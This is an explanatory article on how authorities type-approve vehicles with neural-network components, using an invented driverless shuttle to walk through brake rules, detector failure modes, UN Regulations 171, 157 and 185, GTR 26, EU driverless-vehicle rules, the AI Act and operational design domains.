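# Type approval of learned components in vehicles and machinery

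## Type approval, and why learned components are hard to approve

Type approval, also called homologation, is a public authority's certification that the design of a vehicle or vehicle part meets the applicable rules. The authority grants it before sale, after tests on a few samples, and it covers every unit the maker builds to that design. European countries and many others use this system, but the United States does not.

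Type approval developed around brakes, lamps and seat belts, whose behaviour engineers can specify and measure. Authorities now also receive applications for vehicles in which a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, detects pedestrians or steers.

### Who applies, who tests and who grants

The international basis for type approval is an agreement that European governments made in Geneva in 1958, under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The United Nations (2016) published the current text, Revision 3, which took effect on 14 September 2017 according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making. The agreement has numbered UN Regulations annexed to it, each on one subject, and every member country chooses which of them to apply. A UN Regulation must contain technical requirements and the test methods for showing that they are met. Where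 appropriate, the requirements should concern how well a part performs and leave the maker free to decide how to build it.

A maker submits an application, with drawings and a detailed description, to the approval authority of only one country, such as Germany's KBA or the Netherlands' RDW. A technical service, a testing organisation designated by the authority, then runs the tests or supervises them at the maker's own site. The authority chooses what to test by "worst-casing", which means picking the variant in the application that is likely to do worst, and it records the reason for its choice. Before granting approval, it also checks that the factory has controls to keep later units the same as the approved one, and it reviews those controls at least every three years.

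Each regulation defines "type" in its own way, and the word does not mean "model". For braking, two cars belong to the same type if they do not differ in such respects as maximum mass, the distribution of that mass between the axles, top speed, braking equipment, engine type, gearing and tyre size. Upholstery is not listed because it does not affect braking. The definition therefore includes a theory of what causes the behaviour being tested, and one certificate can cover a million cars only because that theory is good.

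Once one country has granted an approval, every other country that applies the same regulation must accept it without further testing or paperwork. If one of them later finds that the product does not conform, it informs the authority that granted the approval, which normally has three months to have the defect corrected or withdraw the approval. Mutual recognition requires little trust when the criterion is a length in metres, because competent laboratories in different countries should get the same answer, but it requires more when the criterion calls for judgement. The agreement allows for this by requiring an authority that has to make a significant interpretation of a rule to consult the others first and give them fourteen days to reply.

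The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) combines approvals of parts and systems into an approval of the whole vehicle. The maker issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle, and member states may not obstruct the sale of vehicles that comply, except in certain cases, such as under safeguard procedures.

### The American alternative

Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product complies, and no authority examines it first. NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), a handbook from the US road safety regulator, describes the scheme. The maker must exercise "reasonable care" in certifying. If a vehicle breaches a standard or has a safety defect, the maker must notify the owners and provide a remedy. Equipment that no standard covers needs no certificate, but its maker must still remedy defects. NHTSA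 has run its own compliance tests since 1968.

The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, calls the UN system "verify-but-trust" and the US system "trust-but verify". The council is an interested party, and its description slightly exaggerates the contrast, because European authorities also check vehicles after sale. The EU requires each member state to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, with a minimum of five tests. The main difference is that the UN system requires approval from someone outside the company before the first sale, while the US system lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Neural networks are difficult to certify under the US system too, because US law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms, and someone still has to work out what those terms should be for neural networks.

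### A brake, from requirement to certificate

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), on the brakes of passenger cars and light vans, shows the classic method at its best. In the basic test the car brakes from 100 km/h with the engine disconnected. With *v* as the speed in km/h, the stopping distance in metres must satisfy

s ≤ 0.1v + 0.0060v²

which at 100 km/h gives 10 + 60 = 70 metres. The mean deceleration, once the brakes have fully taken hold, must reach 6.43 m/s². The two limits fit together. A car that slows steadily at 6.43 m/s² from 100 km/h travels about 60 metres, which is the second term, and the first term allows it about a third of a second at full speed while the braking force builds up.

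The regulation fixes the test conditions just as tightly. The road is level, the brakes on the hottest axle start at between 65 and 100 °C, and the force on the pedal stays between 65 and 500 newtons. Testers run each test with the car fully loaded, then repeat it with the car unladen. Each test may take up to six stops, including any practice stops. A further test heats the brakes with fifteen applications at 45-second intervals, and they must then still deliver at least 75 per cent of the prescribed performance. Another simulates a failure in the main braking system, and the parts that still work must slow the car at 2.44 m/s² or more.

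A few test stops can justify approving a million cars to drive in all weather for fifteen years because physics makes braking predictable between the tested conditions. The regulation requires braking force to rise steadily as the driver presses harder, and engineers understand how speed, mass and temperature affect stopping distance, so a car that passes at 100 km/h will not fail inexplicably at 83 km/h.

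The test does not check whether anyone presses the pedal in time, which driver licensing used to cover. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank, points out that governments developed separate rules for human drivers and for their vehicles, and that neither set suits a vehicle that drives itself. Automation makes the driver's perception and judgement functions of the product, so type approval has to cover them too.

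### Learned components, and a shuttle

A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by engineers. UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an April draft from a UN working group, uses a similar definition: connectionist systems (networks of simple linked units) trained by machine-learning algorithms. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a network to recognise pedestrians, for example, engineers don't write a description of what a pedestrian looks like. Instead, an algorithm feeds in labelled images, compares the network's output with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights work well on the training images and may also work well on new ones.

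In a vehicle's perception system, learned components can turn camera, radar or laser data into a list of objects and their positions. In planning and motion control, they can compute a path and the steering and braking needed to follow it. An end-to-end system combines these tasks in one network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Other networks monitor the human driver, for instance to detect drowsiness from camera images.

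In an invented example with illustrative figures, a driverless shuttle carries passengers along a fixed 6 km route at up to 30 km/h. It has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Most of that system is ordinary software, but its pedestrian detector is a neural network. The detector takes camera images and outputs boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1. The shuttle brakes for any pedestrian box in its path that scores above 0.5. The network's weights stay frozen after approval. Continuous learning, in which a component keeps changing in use, raises further problems.

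The car-brake formula, used here only as a yardstick, gives a stopping distance of 8.4 metres at 30 km/h. At that speed the shuttle travels 8.3 metres every second, so if the detector finds a pedestrian one second late, the shuttle has already travelled about as far as it would need to brake to a stop.

### A broken camera and a working one

Suppose the cable to the shuttle's camera comes loose and the picture goes black. This is a fault, and protecting against it is part of functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from faults. Engineers know how to handle it: the system can check that images keep arriving, switch to a second sensor, or bring the shuttle to its minimal risk condition, a stable stop.

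Now suppose the camera works perfectly. A woman in a dark raincoat steps out from beside a hedge at dusk. The network performs every calculation correctly but gives a score of 0.31, so the shuttle drives on. A mechanic would find nothing to repair. This kind of danger falls under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that has no fault but does not perform well enough. The international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, which BSI publishes in Britain, makes a similar distinction by listing "output insufficiencies" separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors.

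In *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024), Britain's Department for Transport (DfT) told WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, that several regulations, including the one on car brakes, require a functional safety assessment, but that no UNECE framework existed for assessing AI in a safety-critical system. When a system uses the brakes for a higher-level purpose, the brake regulation's special requirements for complex electronics apply to it only insofar as it directly affects braking. An examiner could therefore find that the shuttle's brakes respond correctly to every command without learning whether the commands come when they should.

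### Why the classic method fits badly

A UN Regulation needs a requirement and a test for it. "Stop within 70 metres" is a complete requirement, but "detect every pedestrian" leaves open whether to count a man lying in the road, a child in a dinosaur costume or a life-size figure on the side of a bus. Engineers train a network to detect pedestrians because they cannot write a rule for doing so. An authority could instead require the detector to find 99.9 per cent of the pedestrians in a fixed set of images, but the choice of images would then define the requirement. The ITF warns that evaluation on known, predefined scenarios can lead makers to overfit, that is, to tune a system to the test at the expense of its performance on the road. It recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios.

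Learned components are also hard to approve because they can receive so many different inputs. One colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels consists of about 6.2 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has about fifteen million digits. Hardly any of these images would ever occur on a street, but even a coarse description of a person in those that could, with ten kinds of clothing, eight postures, six lighting conditions, five weather conditions, four degrees of concealment and twenty positions, gives 192,000 combinations. That count leaves out objects the person might have with them, such as a pushchair.

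Six test stops can cover the endless combinations of speed, load and temperature a brake meets, because its response changes smoothly and in a known direction. No comparable law connects a neural network's response to one image with its response to the next. For the same reason, nobody can look through the possible pedestrians and identify the hardest one for a given set of weights, as an engineer can identify the heaviest variant of a car for a worst-case test.

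Production is easier to control for learned components. Brake discs vary from batch to batch, whereas a frozen network can be copied exactly, and comparing files would show that shuttle number 400 has the same detector as number 1. But type approval mainly guards against differences between the sample and later units, and with a learned component the differences that matter are in the streets where the vehicle drives. This is one reason the UN regulation on automated driving also relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

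### How learned components fail

The UN working group had catalogued 23 risks by April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a fuller draft from May, includes black-box behaviour, lack of robustness, distribution shift and insufficient test coverage among the risks. Five failure modes matter most for the shuttle, and the examples are again illustrative.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. If the shuttle's maker collected images from April to September, the detector may miss far more people after the first snowfall, when they wear hoods and bulky coats and the background is white. Distribution shift can also arise after approval, for example when a new kind of electric scooter becomes popular along the route. The working group lists a related risk, concept drift, among the risks of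 operation.

The detector often fails to signal its own uncertainty. Its score looks like a probability, but it comes from the same weights as the rest of the output, and ordinary training does not force it down when the input is unlike anything in the data. The detector might classify a man carrying a large sheet of cardboard across the road as a traffic sign, with a score of 0.97. Such confident errors are dangerous because they would not trigger the obvious safeguard, a rule that slows the shuttle whenever scores are low.

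Networks can also react sharply to changes too small for a person to notice, partly because small shifts in many inputs can add up. If a unit sums many weighted inputs and every input shifts by a tiny amount ε, the total can shift by as much as ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum grows with the number of inputs, and an image has millions. In the shuttle, a few raindrops on the lens could make a pedestrian's box vanish and reappear from one frame to the next, even though the two images would look identical to a passenger.

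A good test result can hide a weakness that an examiner would want to find. Suppose that most pedestrians in the training images stand on zebra crossings. The stripes then help to predict a pedestrian, and because training reinforces whatever reduces error, the network comes to depend partly on them. If the test images come from the same collection and share this coincidence, the network scores well in testing too. It may still miss a pedestrian at a bus stop with no road markings.

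Opaque reasoning also makes failures harder to fix. If a car takes 90 metres to stop, a mechanic can take the wheel off and find the worn brake lining, but when a detector misses a pedestrian, the cause is spread over millions of weights, none of which stands for "raincoat" or "dusk". Engineers can add similar images and retrain the detector, but retraining changes weights throughout the network, so they must then check that the new version can still do everything the old one could.

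Participants in UN meetings have drawn quite different conclusions from these difficulties. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Russia's expert argued in 2021 that AI is software and therefore a design feature, that regulators should set no design requirements for it, and that its performance was impossible to verify; any treatment of the risks could form part of an audit. The claim about verification goes too far, because a technical service can measure how often a detector misses pedestrians in a given sample. But it lacks the physics needed to infer from that sample how the detector will perform on the street. Others have moved in a similar direction on audits. Britain and Germany observed in UNECE's *AI* (2025) that makers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, and that authorities and technical services had no frame of reference for auditing how the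 makers had developed it. WP.29 set up the working group in March 2025 to help supply one. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group's reference document was still a draft in September 2026, with the formal version due in June 2027.

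## Finding which approval rules apply

The approval rules for a road vehicle depend on what its system does and where the maker wants to sell the vehicle. So far, they hardly depend on whether the system contains a neural network. The same pedestrian detector can therefore come under the rules for driver assistance in a car whose driver must watch the road, and under the quite different rules for automated driving systems in the driverless shuttle, where nobody on board can make up for what it misses.

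### Who is driving

Regulators use a scale of automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 2 the vehicle steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At level 3 the system does all the driving within its stated conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4 the system can also bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help. The line between levels 2 and 3 matters most in law because the system is considered to be driving from level 3 upward.

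UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, covers level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The driver stays responsible. The system must check that the driver is paying attention and, if not, give warnings and eventually stop the car. The regulation accepts that such a system will not recognise every situation and may not follow every country's traffic rules, and it relies on the driver to compensate. This is lenient on a learned component, since the driver is supposed to notice a pedestrian the component misses. But the regulation also warns that drivers supervise less as systems get better, and that monitoring can detect physical signs of inattention but not whether the driver is thinking about something else.

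The wording of Regulation 171 shows where learned components will cause trouble. The regulation uses "the system shall" for results that the drafters always expect, "shall aim to" for results that circumstances may prevent, and "shall be designed to" for requirements that an examiner can check more easily by studying the design, for example its control strategies, than by testing performance. Studying the design works when engineers have written the control strategy down. The design documents for a neural network describe its structure and training, but they contain no rule for telling a pedestrian from a hedge.

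UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, took effect in January 2021 and was the first UN regulation for a level 3 system. It originally allowed the system to drive at up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists where the two directions of traffic are physically separated. Restricting the system to such roads made perception much easier, but the shuttle's maker cannot do the same on a route with bus stops and zebra crossings. Germany's KBA granted the first approval, for a Mercedes-Benz system, in December 2021. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an otherwise useful overview by lawyers, wrongly lists Regulation 157 under driver assistance, although a lane-keeping system approved under it does the driving while switched on.

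A maker can partly choose whether its system counts as driver assistance or automated driving, because the level of automation depends partly on what the maker expects of the driver. A company that doubts its detector can keep the driver responsible and apply under Regulation 171. CLEPA, the association of European parts suppliers, calls for pragmatism about this boundary in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that drivers can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and pay less attention.

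### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

In June 2026 WP.29 adopted two texts on automated driving systems, with the same technical requirements but under different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, which provides for mutual recognition of approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. A GTR is a template that creates no certificate and no mutual recognition, and each country decides whether and how to write it into national law.

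UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties supported GTR 26 on 24 June, among them the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Such broad agreement is unusual for vehicle rules, and the form of the texts probably helped. Japan's representative explained in March that the drafts rely more on the maker's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Countries with very different legal systems can more easily agree to require a convincing safety argument than to adopt a common list of tests.

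Regulation 185 and GTR 26 both apply from level 3 upward. Regulation 185 covers passenger vehicles, including buses (categories M1 to M3), goods vehicles (N1 to N3) and light four-wheeled vehicles (L6 and L7). GTR 26 uses the vehicle classes of the 1998 Agreement. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for GTR 26, names categories 1 and 2, which are vehicles with four or more wheels for carrying people and goods. Both texts cover the shuttle.

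Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of the text on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, the regulation is adopted and takes effect the same day, around 30 January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted entry into force about a month after the June vote, but the formal notice rules that out for Regulation 185. Even after adoption, the regulation does not bind a country that has given notice that it disagrees or that it does not intend to apply the regulation from that date.

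The first applicants will have to work with unfinished documents. A common guide is planned for makers, authorities and inspection bodies, covering the requirements and the evidence that can meet them. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the guide's possible adoption date, so an authority could receive an application under Regulation 185 before the guide is official. GlobalAutoRegs reports that British officials have already found requirements in the regulation that no assessment provision covers, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. The working group behind the texts will continue for another three years. Under a request for authorisation to amend the texts, there would be at least two rounds of changes, with final drafts by January 2029.

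One open question is who may apply for approval. Britain proposed in October 2026 that WP.29's experts consider approving an automated driving system as a "separate technical unit", as authorities already do with some other equipment. A company that supplies driving systems to several vehicle makers could then have its system audited once. The British paper also lists drawbacks: some requirements are hard to divide between supplier and vehicle maker, either company might withhold information from the other, and legal responsibility could become unclear. It suggests that validation should still happen in vehicles. That seems essential for a learned component, because moving a camera half a metre higher changes every image the network receives.

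### The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles

The EU set its own rules before the UN did. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how to approve the automated driving system of a "fully automated" vehicle. Vehicles that still need a driver to be available fall under UN Regulation 157 instead. The EU regulation covers three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area; travelling "hub-to-hub" on a predefined route with fixed start and end points; and automated valet parking, where a car parks itself. The shuttle has a fixed 6 km route, which fits the hub-to-hub category, so its maker would seek EU type approval under this regulation until Regulation 185 takes effect.

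The EU regulation suits learned components better than its age might suggest. Its definition of "operational safety" covers hazards that arise without any fault in the system, and it gives "false/missed detection" as an example. The approval therefore covers a system's failure to detect a woman in a dark raincoat. The maker must pass tests and also document that its system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant traffic scenarios.

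The definition of a vehicle type is less helpful because it has no list of physical properties like the one for brakes. Two driverless vehicles belong to the same type if they do not differ in "the system characteristics and design" of the automated driving system, or in vehicle features that significantly influence its performance. Regulation 171 uses nearly the same words. Neither definition makes clear whether a detector with retrained weights still has the same design.

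Driverless vehicles have been able to enter the EU market through a small-series scheme, which exempts them from certain type-approval rules as long as no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type are registered across the Union each year. If each town ran 12 shuttles, an invented figure, the shuttle's maker could supply 125 towns a year within this limit. A company planning robotaxi fleets for several large cities would reach it much sooner.

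The Commission had planned to adopt requirements for unlimited series by July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which took effect in late March 2026, was the first relaxation, and it lifts the limit only for automated valet parking. The Commission's reasons were that the technology for valet parking was ready and that amended UN rules on steering and braking now allowed cars with both a manual and a driverless mode to meet the ordinary requirements. Much of the difficulty with driverless vehicles comes from older rules that assume a driver. WP.29's members addressed many of these in June 2026 by amending roughly 90 other UN regulations to clarify how they apply to automated vehicles, including vehicles without driver controls.

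The amendment allows unlimited numbers for parking but adds stricter conditions. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path in the direction of travel. The maker specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers then place that object in the car's path in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The maker therefore partly determines how difficult its own test is, though the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and may add test conditions. The shuttle also keeps to 30 km/h, but it remains subject to the limit of 1,500 because it carries passengers along public streets.

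EU approval does not entitle the shuttle to operate, because member states still regulate the circulation of driverless vehicles and the safety of local transport services. They need not designate any routes for driverless vehicles. A maker with a certificate from the Dutch RDW may still have to persuade a German town, and the authorities responsible for its roads, to let the vehicle operate there.

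Regulation 185 will add another way into the EU market. The EU brings UN regulations into its type-approval system either as requirements or as alternatives to its own legislation (European Commission, 2025). Inside Global Tech expects the EU to incorporate Regulation 185 soon after adoption. Whether the EU makes it a requirement or an alternative will matter to companies that have already based their documentation on the 2022 EU regulation.

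### The United States, Britain and China

An American maker of the shuttle would need no approval for its detector. It would not have to certify the driving system either, since no federal safety standard for such systems was in force in May 2026. GTR 26 changes little in the short run. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 Agreement is expected to begin a national process to incorporate some or all of a GTR, and to notify WP.29 in writing if it finds that it cannot. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the US law firm Sidley, considers it almost certain that the United States will not turn the text into federal rules. The draft GTR contained requirements that are less objective than US law demands, such as that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision".

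In the US, NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance on 31 July 2026. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems, so the GTR's main ideas may reach American makers without becoming law. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. It would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and is intended to replace the present state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

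Britain applies UN Regulations, but under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 a vehicle with type approval also needs the government's authorisation as self-driving, which depends on whether it can drive itself safely and legally. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the maker or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. Type approval alone does not assign this responsibility. If nobody on board is in charge, as in the shuttle, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. In 2025 the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

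China has gone furthest in turning the new international regulation, GTR 26, into binding national law. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, for level 3 and level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, appeared on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* (刘, 2026) reports that, according to the industry ministry, the standard covers all of the GTR's core technical content, sets more detailed requirements for each level and adds uniform test scenarios. The standard thus restores some fixed tests where the GTR left the choice open. This makes results easier to compare, but it also risks the overfitting that the ITF warns against. China issued its first conditional permits for level 3 cars, covering two models, in December 2025.

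The standard is also more concrete about what the system must do when it can no longer continue. If the driver of a level 3 car does not respond to a request to take over, the system must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, the system must at least stop the car in its lane. An examiner can test compliance on a track whether or not a neural network planned the manoeuvre.

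### How the EU's AI Act treats vehicles and machines

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies only indirectly to most vehicles. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product that is covered by the EU laws in Annex I and needs third-party assessment. The shuttle's detector meets both conditions, but the consequences of being high-risk depend on which of Annex I's two parts lists the product's own law.

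| Annex I | Products relevant here | Effect of the AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Section A | Machinery | High-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product's own law |
| Section B | Cars, buses and lorries; tractors; two- and three-wheelers and quadricycles; rail systems; marine equipment | High-risk requirements reach the product only through future rules under its own law |

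Article 2(2) exempts products covered by Section B from nearly all of the Act. Only the classification rule, a review clause and a set of amendments to the sector laws still apply. Those amendments require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts certain new rules on AI safety components. The requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness.

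This matters for the shuttle because one of the amended provisions, Article 11 of Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, is the legal basis for the EU's rules on driverless vehicles. The recitals of the March 2026 amendment on valet parking do not mention the AI Act, but under the Act's original timetable the duty to take it into account began only on 2 August 2026. The next substantial revision of the rules will therefore be one of the first to show how the duty applies in practice. The requirements on training data would carry over quite easily to a pedestrian detector, but those on human oversight would need more thought because the shuttle is meant to run without anyone supervising it from the driving seat.

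Similar machines can fall under different sections. A driverless tractor falls under Section B, while a field robot that legally counts as machinery falls under Section A, even if both use the same detector. Machinery makers have objected to meeting two sets of requirements. In its "digital omnibus" on AI of November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for products from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest, and left cars, tractors, trains and marine equipment in Section B. Negotiators in 2026 also considered whether to move machinery out of Section A, so a machine builder should work from the current consolidated Act rather than the 2024 text.

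### Whether vehicle rules need clauses on AI

The AI Act may bring AI requirements into European vehicle law, but many experts at WP.29 doubt that vehicle rules should mention AI. *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), from the international carmakers' organisation OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA, argues against mentioning it. OICA's expert told the UN meeting that existing vehicle regulations still worked for the ways makers were then using AI and machine learning. Canada's expert also preferred technology-neutral requirements, which state a required result and let the maker choose how to achieve it.

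One reason for this preference is that a pedestrian is equally at risk whether a neural network or a hand-written program fails to detect her, so the required result should be the same for both. Another is that rules about a particular technique become outdated. A clause written for the image-recognition networks of 2020 might not fit a system in which one network does all the driving, and manufacturers could redesign or relabel their software to avoid it.

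The replies at the same meeting were mostly about evidence. Britain's expert said that systems developed with machine learning are hard to test, and later wanted provisions on training data. Japan's expert was concerned about the technology after deployment. France's expert welcomed the principle that makers should validate software and then freeze it, and noted that the technology can change over time and may not give repeatable results. Germany's expert questioned whether recommendations alone would be too weak. The neutral requirement still applies despite these objections, but they cast doubt on whether an examiner can tell, with the usual methods, that a neural network meets it.

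The two camps have always overlapped somewhat. Later in 2023, the makers' associations CLEPA and OICA joined a road safety charity, the FIA Foundation, to file *Proposal amendment to the draft resolution with guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, which concerned guidance and not binding rules. The FIA's motoring clubs do press for transparency, but their June 2026 statement asks for drivers to get clear information on a system's limits and on who is responsible when it drives. A maker could provide this without being able to explain why its detector scored the woman in the raincoat at 0.31.

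The new UN rules are largely technology neutral. University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) quotes Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, describing their approach that way. Sidley's analysis of the draft GTR found no quantitative performance requirements and no obligation to use any particular technology. AI did come up during the drafting. In December 2025, the makers filed CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025) to clarify a statement on its use. But in October 2026, just over three months after GTR 26 was adopted, Japan was still proposing that experts discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, which suggests that the adopted text has few or no requirements specific to them.

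Japan's proposal, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, starts from three difficulties with end-to-end driving: outsiders can see little of how the network reaches its decisions, its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Experts would first identify the problems, then discuss possible requirements, and only then consider amendments. The same month, the Netherlands proposed a different approach, in which makers would run an "AI management system" covering data, model development, validation and changes, similar to the management systems they already run for cybersecurity and software updates. The Dutch paper presents this as a way to avoid AI test procedures for individual products and the re-approval of updated models.

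The Dutch plan would give auditors something specific to examine, and it could keep the required results technology-neutral. Its weak point is the promise to avoid re-approval. An audit can show that a company collects winter images and checks every retrained network, but a company with good procedures can still produce a detector that misses people in dark coats. In January 2026, Canada's representative warned against treating regulation of AI as mature enough. That is a fair reason not to write detailed technical limits yet, but a weaker reason to leave out duties that experts already understand, such as recording which data the maker used to train the detector and which version the authority examined.

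## Defining the operational design domain

A shuttle's maker must state where and when the vehicle is designed to operate before it can show that the vehicle is safe. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). A shuttle that must detect pedestrians by day on one street needs a far less capable detector than one that must do so at night in any town, so the choice of ODD largely determines how hard the rest of the approval will be.

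Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles, the operational design domain (ODD) can restrict the environment, place and time of day, and can require that certain traffic or road features be present or absent. The ODD also affects how much risk is acceptable, because the regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. A manufacturer that excludes snow makes detection easier, but its vehicle must then match human drivers on roads without snow, where they presumably crash less.

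### Writing an ODD for the shuttle

The maker lists the conditions that affect the system, sets a limit for each, and decides how the vehicle will recognise that limit and what it will do on reaching it. The EU regulation leaves the limits to the maker but requires the system to be able to recognise at least precipitation, time of day, light intensity, fog or mist, road and lane markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area. For the invented shuttle, the result might look like this, with illustrative limits.

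| Condition | Limit | How the shuttle recognises it | What it does at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | Rain up to 2.5 mm an hour; no snow | Rain sensor; neural network for snow | Slows, then stops at the nearest safe place |
| Time of day | 07:00 to 19:00 | Clock | Starts no trip that would end after 19:00 |
| Light | At least 10 lux at street level | Light sensor | Slows, then stops at the nearest safe place |
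| Fog or mist | Visibility of at least 100 m | Neural network reading camera images | Slows, then stops at the nearest safe place |
| Markings | Lane edges visible | Neural network reading camera images | Stops |
| Road category | Two-lane town streets | Stored map | Does not enter other roads |
| Area | The fixed 6 km route | Satellite positioning and stored map | Stops before the end of the route |

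A limit is useful only if two people would agree on whether it has been exceeded. "Light rain" is therefore too vague and needs a figure such as 2.5 mm an hour, which meteorologists commonly use as its ceiling. But a rain sensor on a windscreen detects drops on the glass, not millimetres an hour, so the maker has to find out which reading corresponds to the limit, both at a standstill and at 30 km/h, and leave a margin for error. If the sensor can read 20 per cent too low, the shuttle should react at an indicated 2.0 mm an hour.

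### What must happen at the edge

Under the EU regulation, the system must determine whether the conditions for switching on are met, detect when one of them no longer holds, and anticipate leaving the ODD. When it reaches the boundary, it must perform a manoeuvre that ends in the minimal risk condition and warn any on-board or remote operator. The system should aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s² and to stop in the safest place the traffic and road allow.

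If the shuttle carries standing passengers, a stricter limit of 2.4 m/s² normally applies to braking and cornering combined. The stopping distance at a steady deceleration is *v*²/2*a*, which from 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) gives 69.4/4.8, or about 14.5 metres. The shuttle must therefore recognise the end of its route at least that far ahead, which is easy with a map. It can anticipate a time-of-day limit even earlier. It has hardly any warning of a bank of fog unless a weather station on the route reports it first, in which case the sensible response is not to start the trip.

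Stopping also has drawbacks. The vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone, so a shuttle that stops for fog may stand in the street until the fog lifts. Someone could drive it away manually, but the regulation limits a vehicle to 6 km/h if its manual controls are only for maintenance and recovery. At that speed, driving from the middle of the route to the nearer end would take half an hour.

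The regulation requires examiners to look at both kinds of error. They must check critical scenarios, including the system reaching its ODD boundary, and confirm that the vehicle does not disrupt traffic, for example by blocking the lane with too many emergency stops. Under the European Commission's amendment of March 2026, a car in automated valet parking that only appears to have left its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside. The amendment makes no such exception for shuttles.

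### What UN Regulation 185 and the taxonomies add

According to Sidley's account of the draft of GTR 26, the counterpart to UN Regulation 185, a manufacturer must describe geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic. The EU's seven conditions omit other road users and traffic, although the EU's definition of an ODD could include them. These may matter most for a pedestrian detector, because the same street in the same weather can have three people on it at one time and a crowd when school ends.

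According to a German comment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, Annex 7 of Regulation 185 deals with ODD analysis. Such an analysis turns a list of conditions into a list of things the vehicle must be able to do, which the UN texts call behavioural competencies. If the shuttle's route includes a bus stop, people will sometimes run across the road to catch a bus, so the system must detect them and brake, and someone must test whether it can. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected to the GTR's use of the concept because the draft did not say how to measure a competency or what would count as a pass. That is a fair complaint about certification, but the analysis still helps manufacturers find situations that a list of weather limits would miss.

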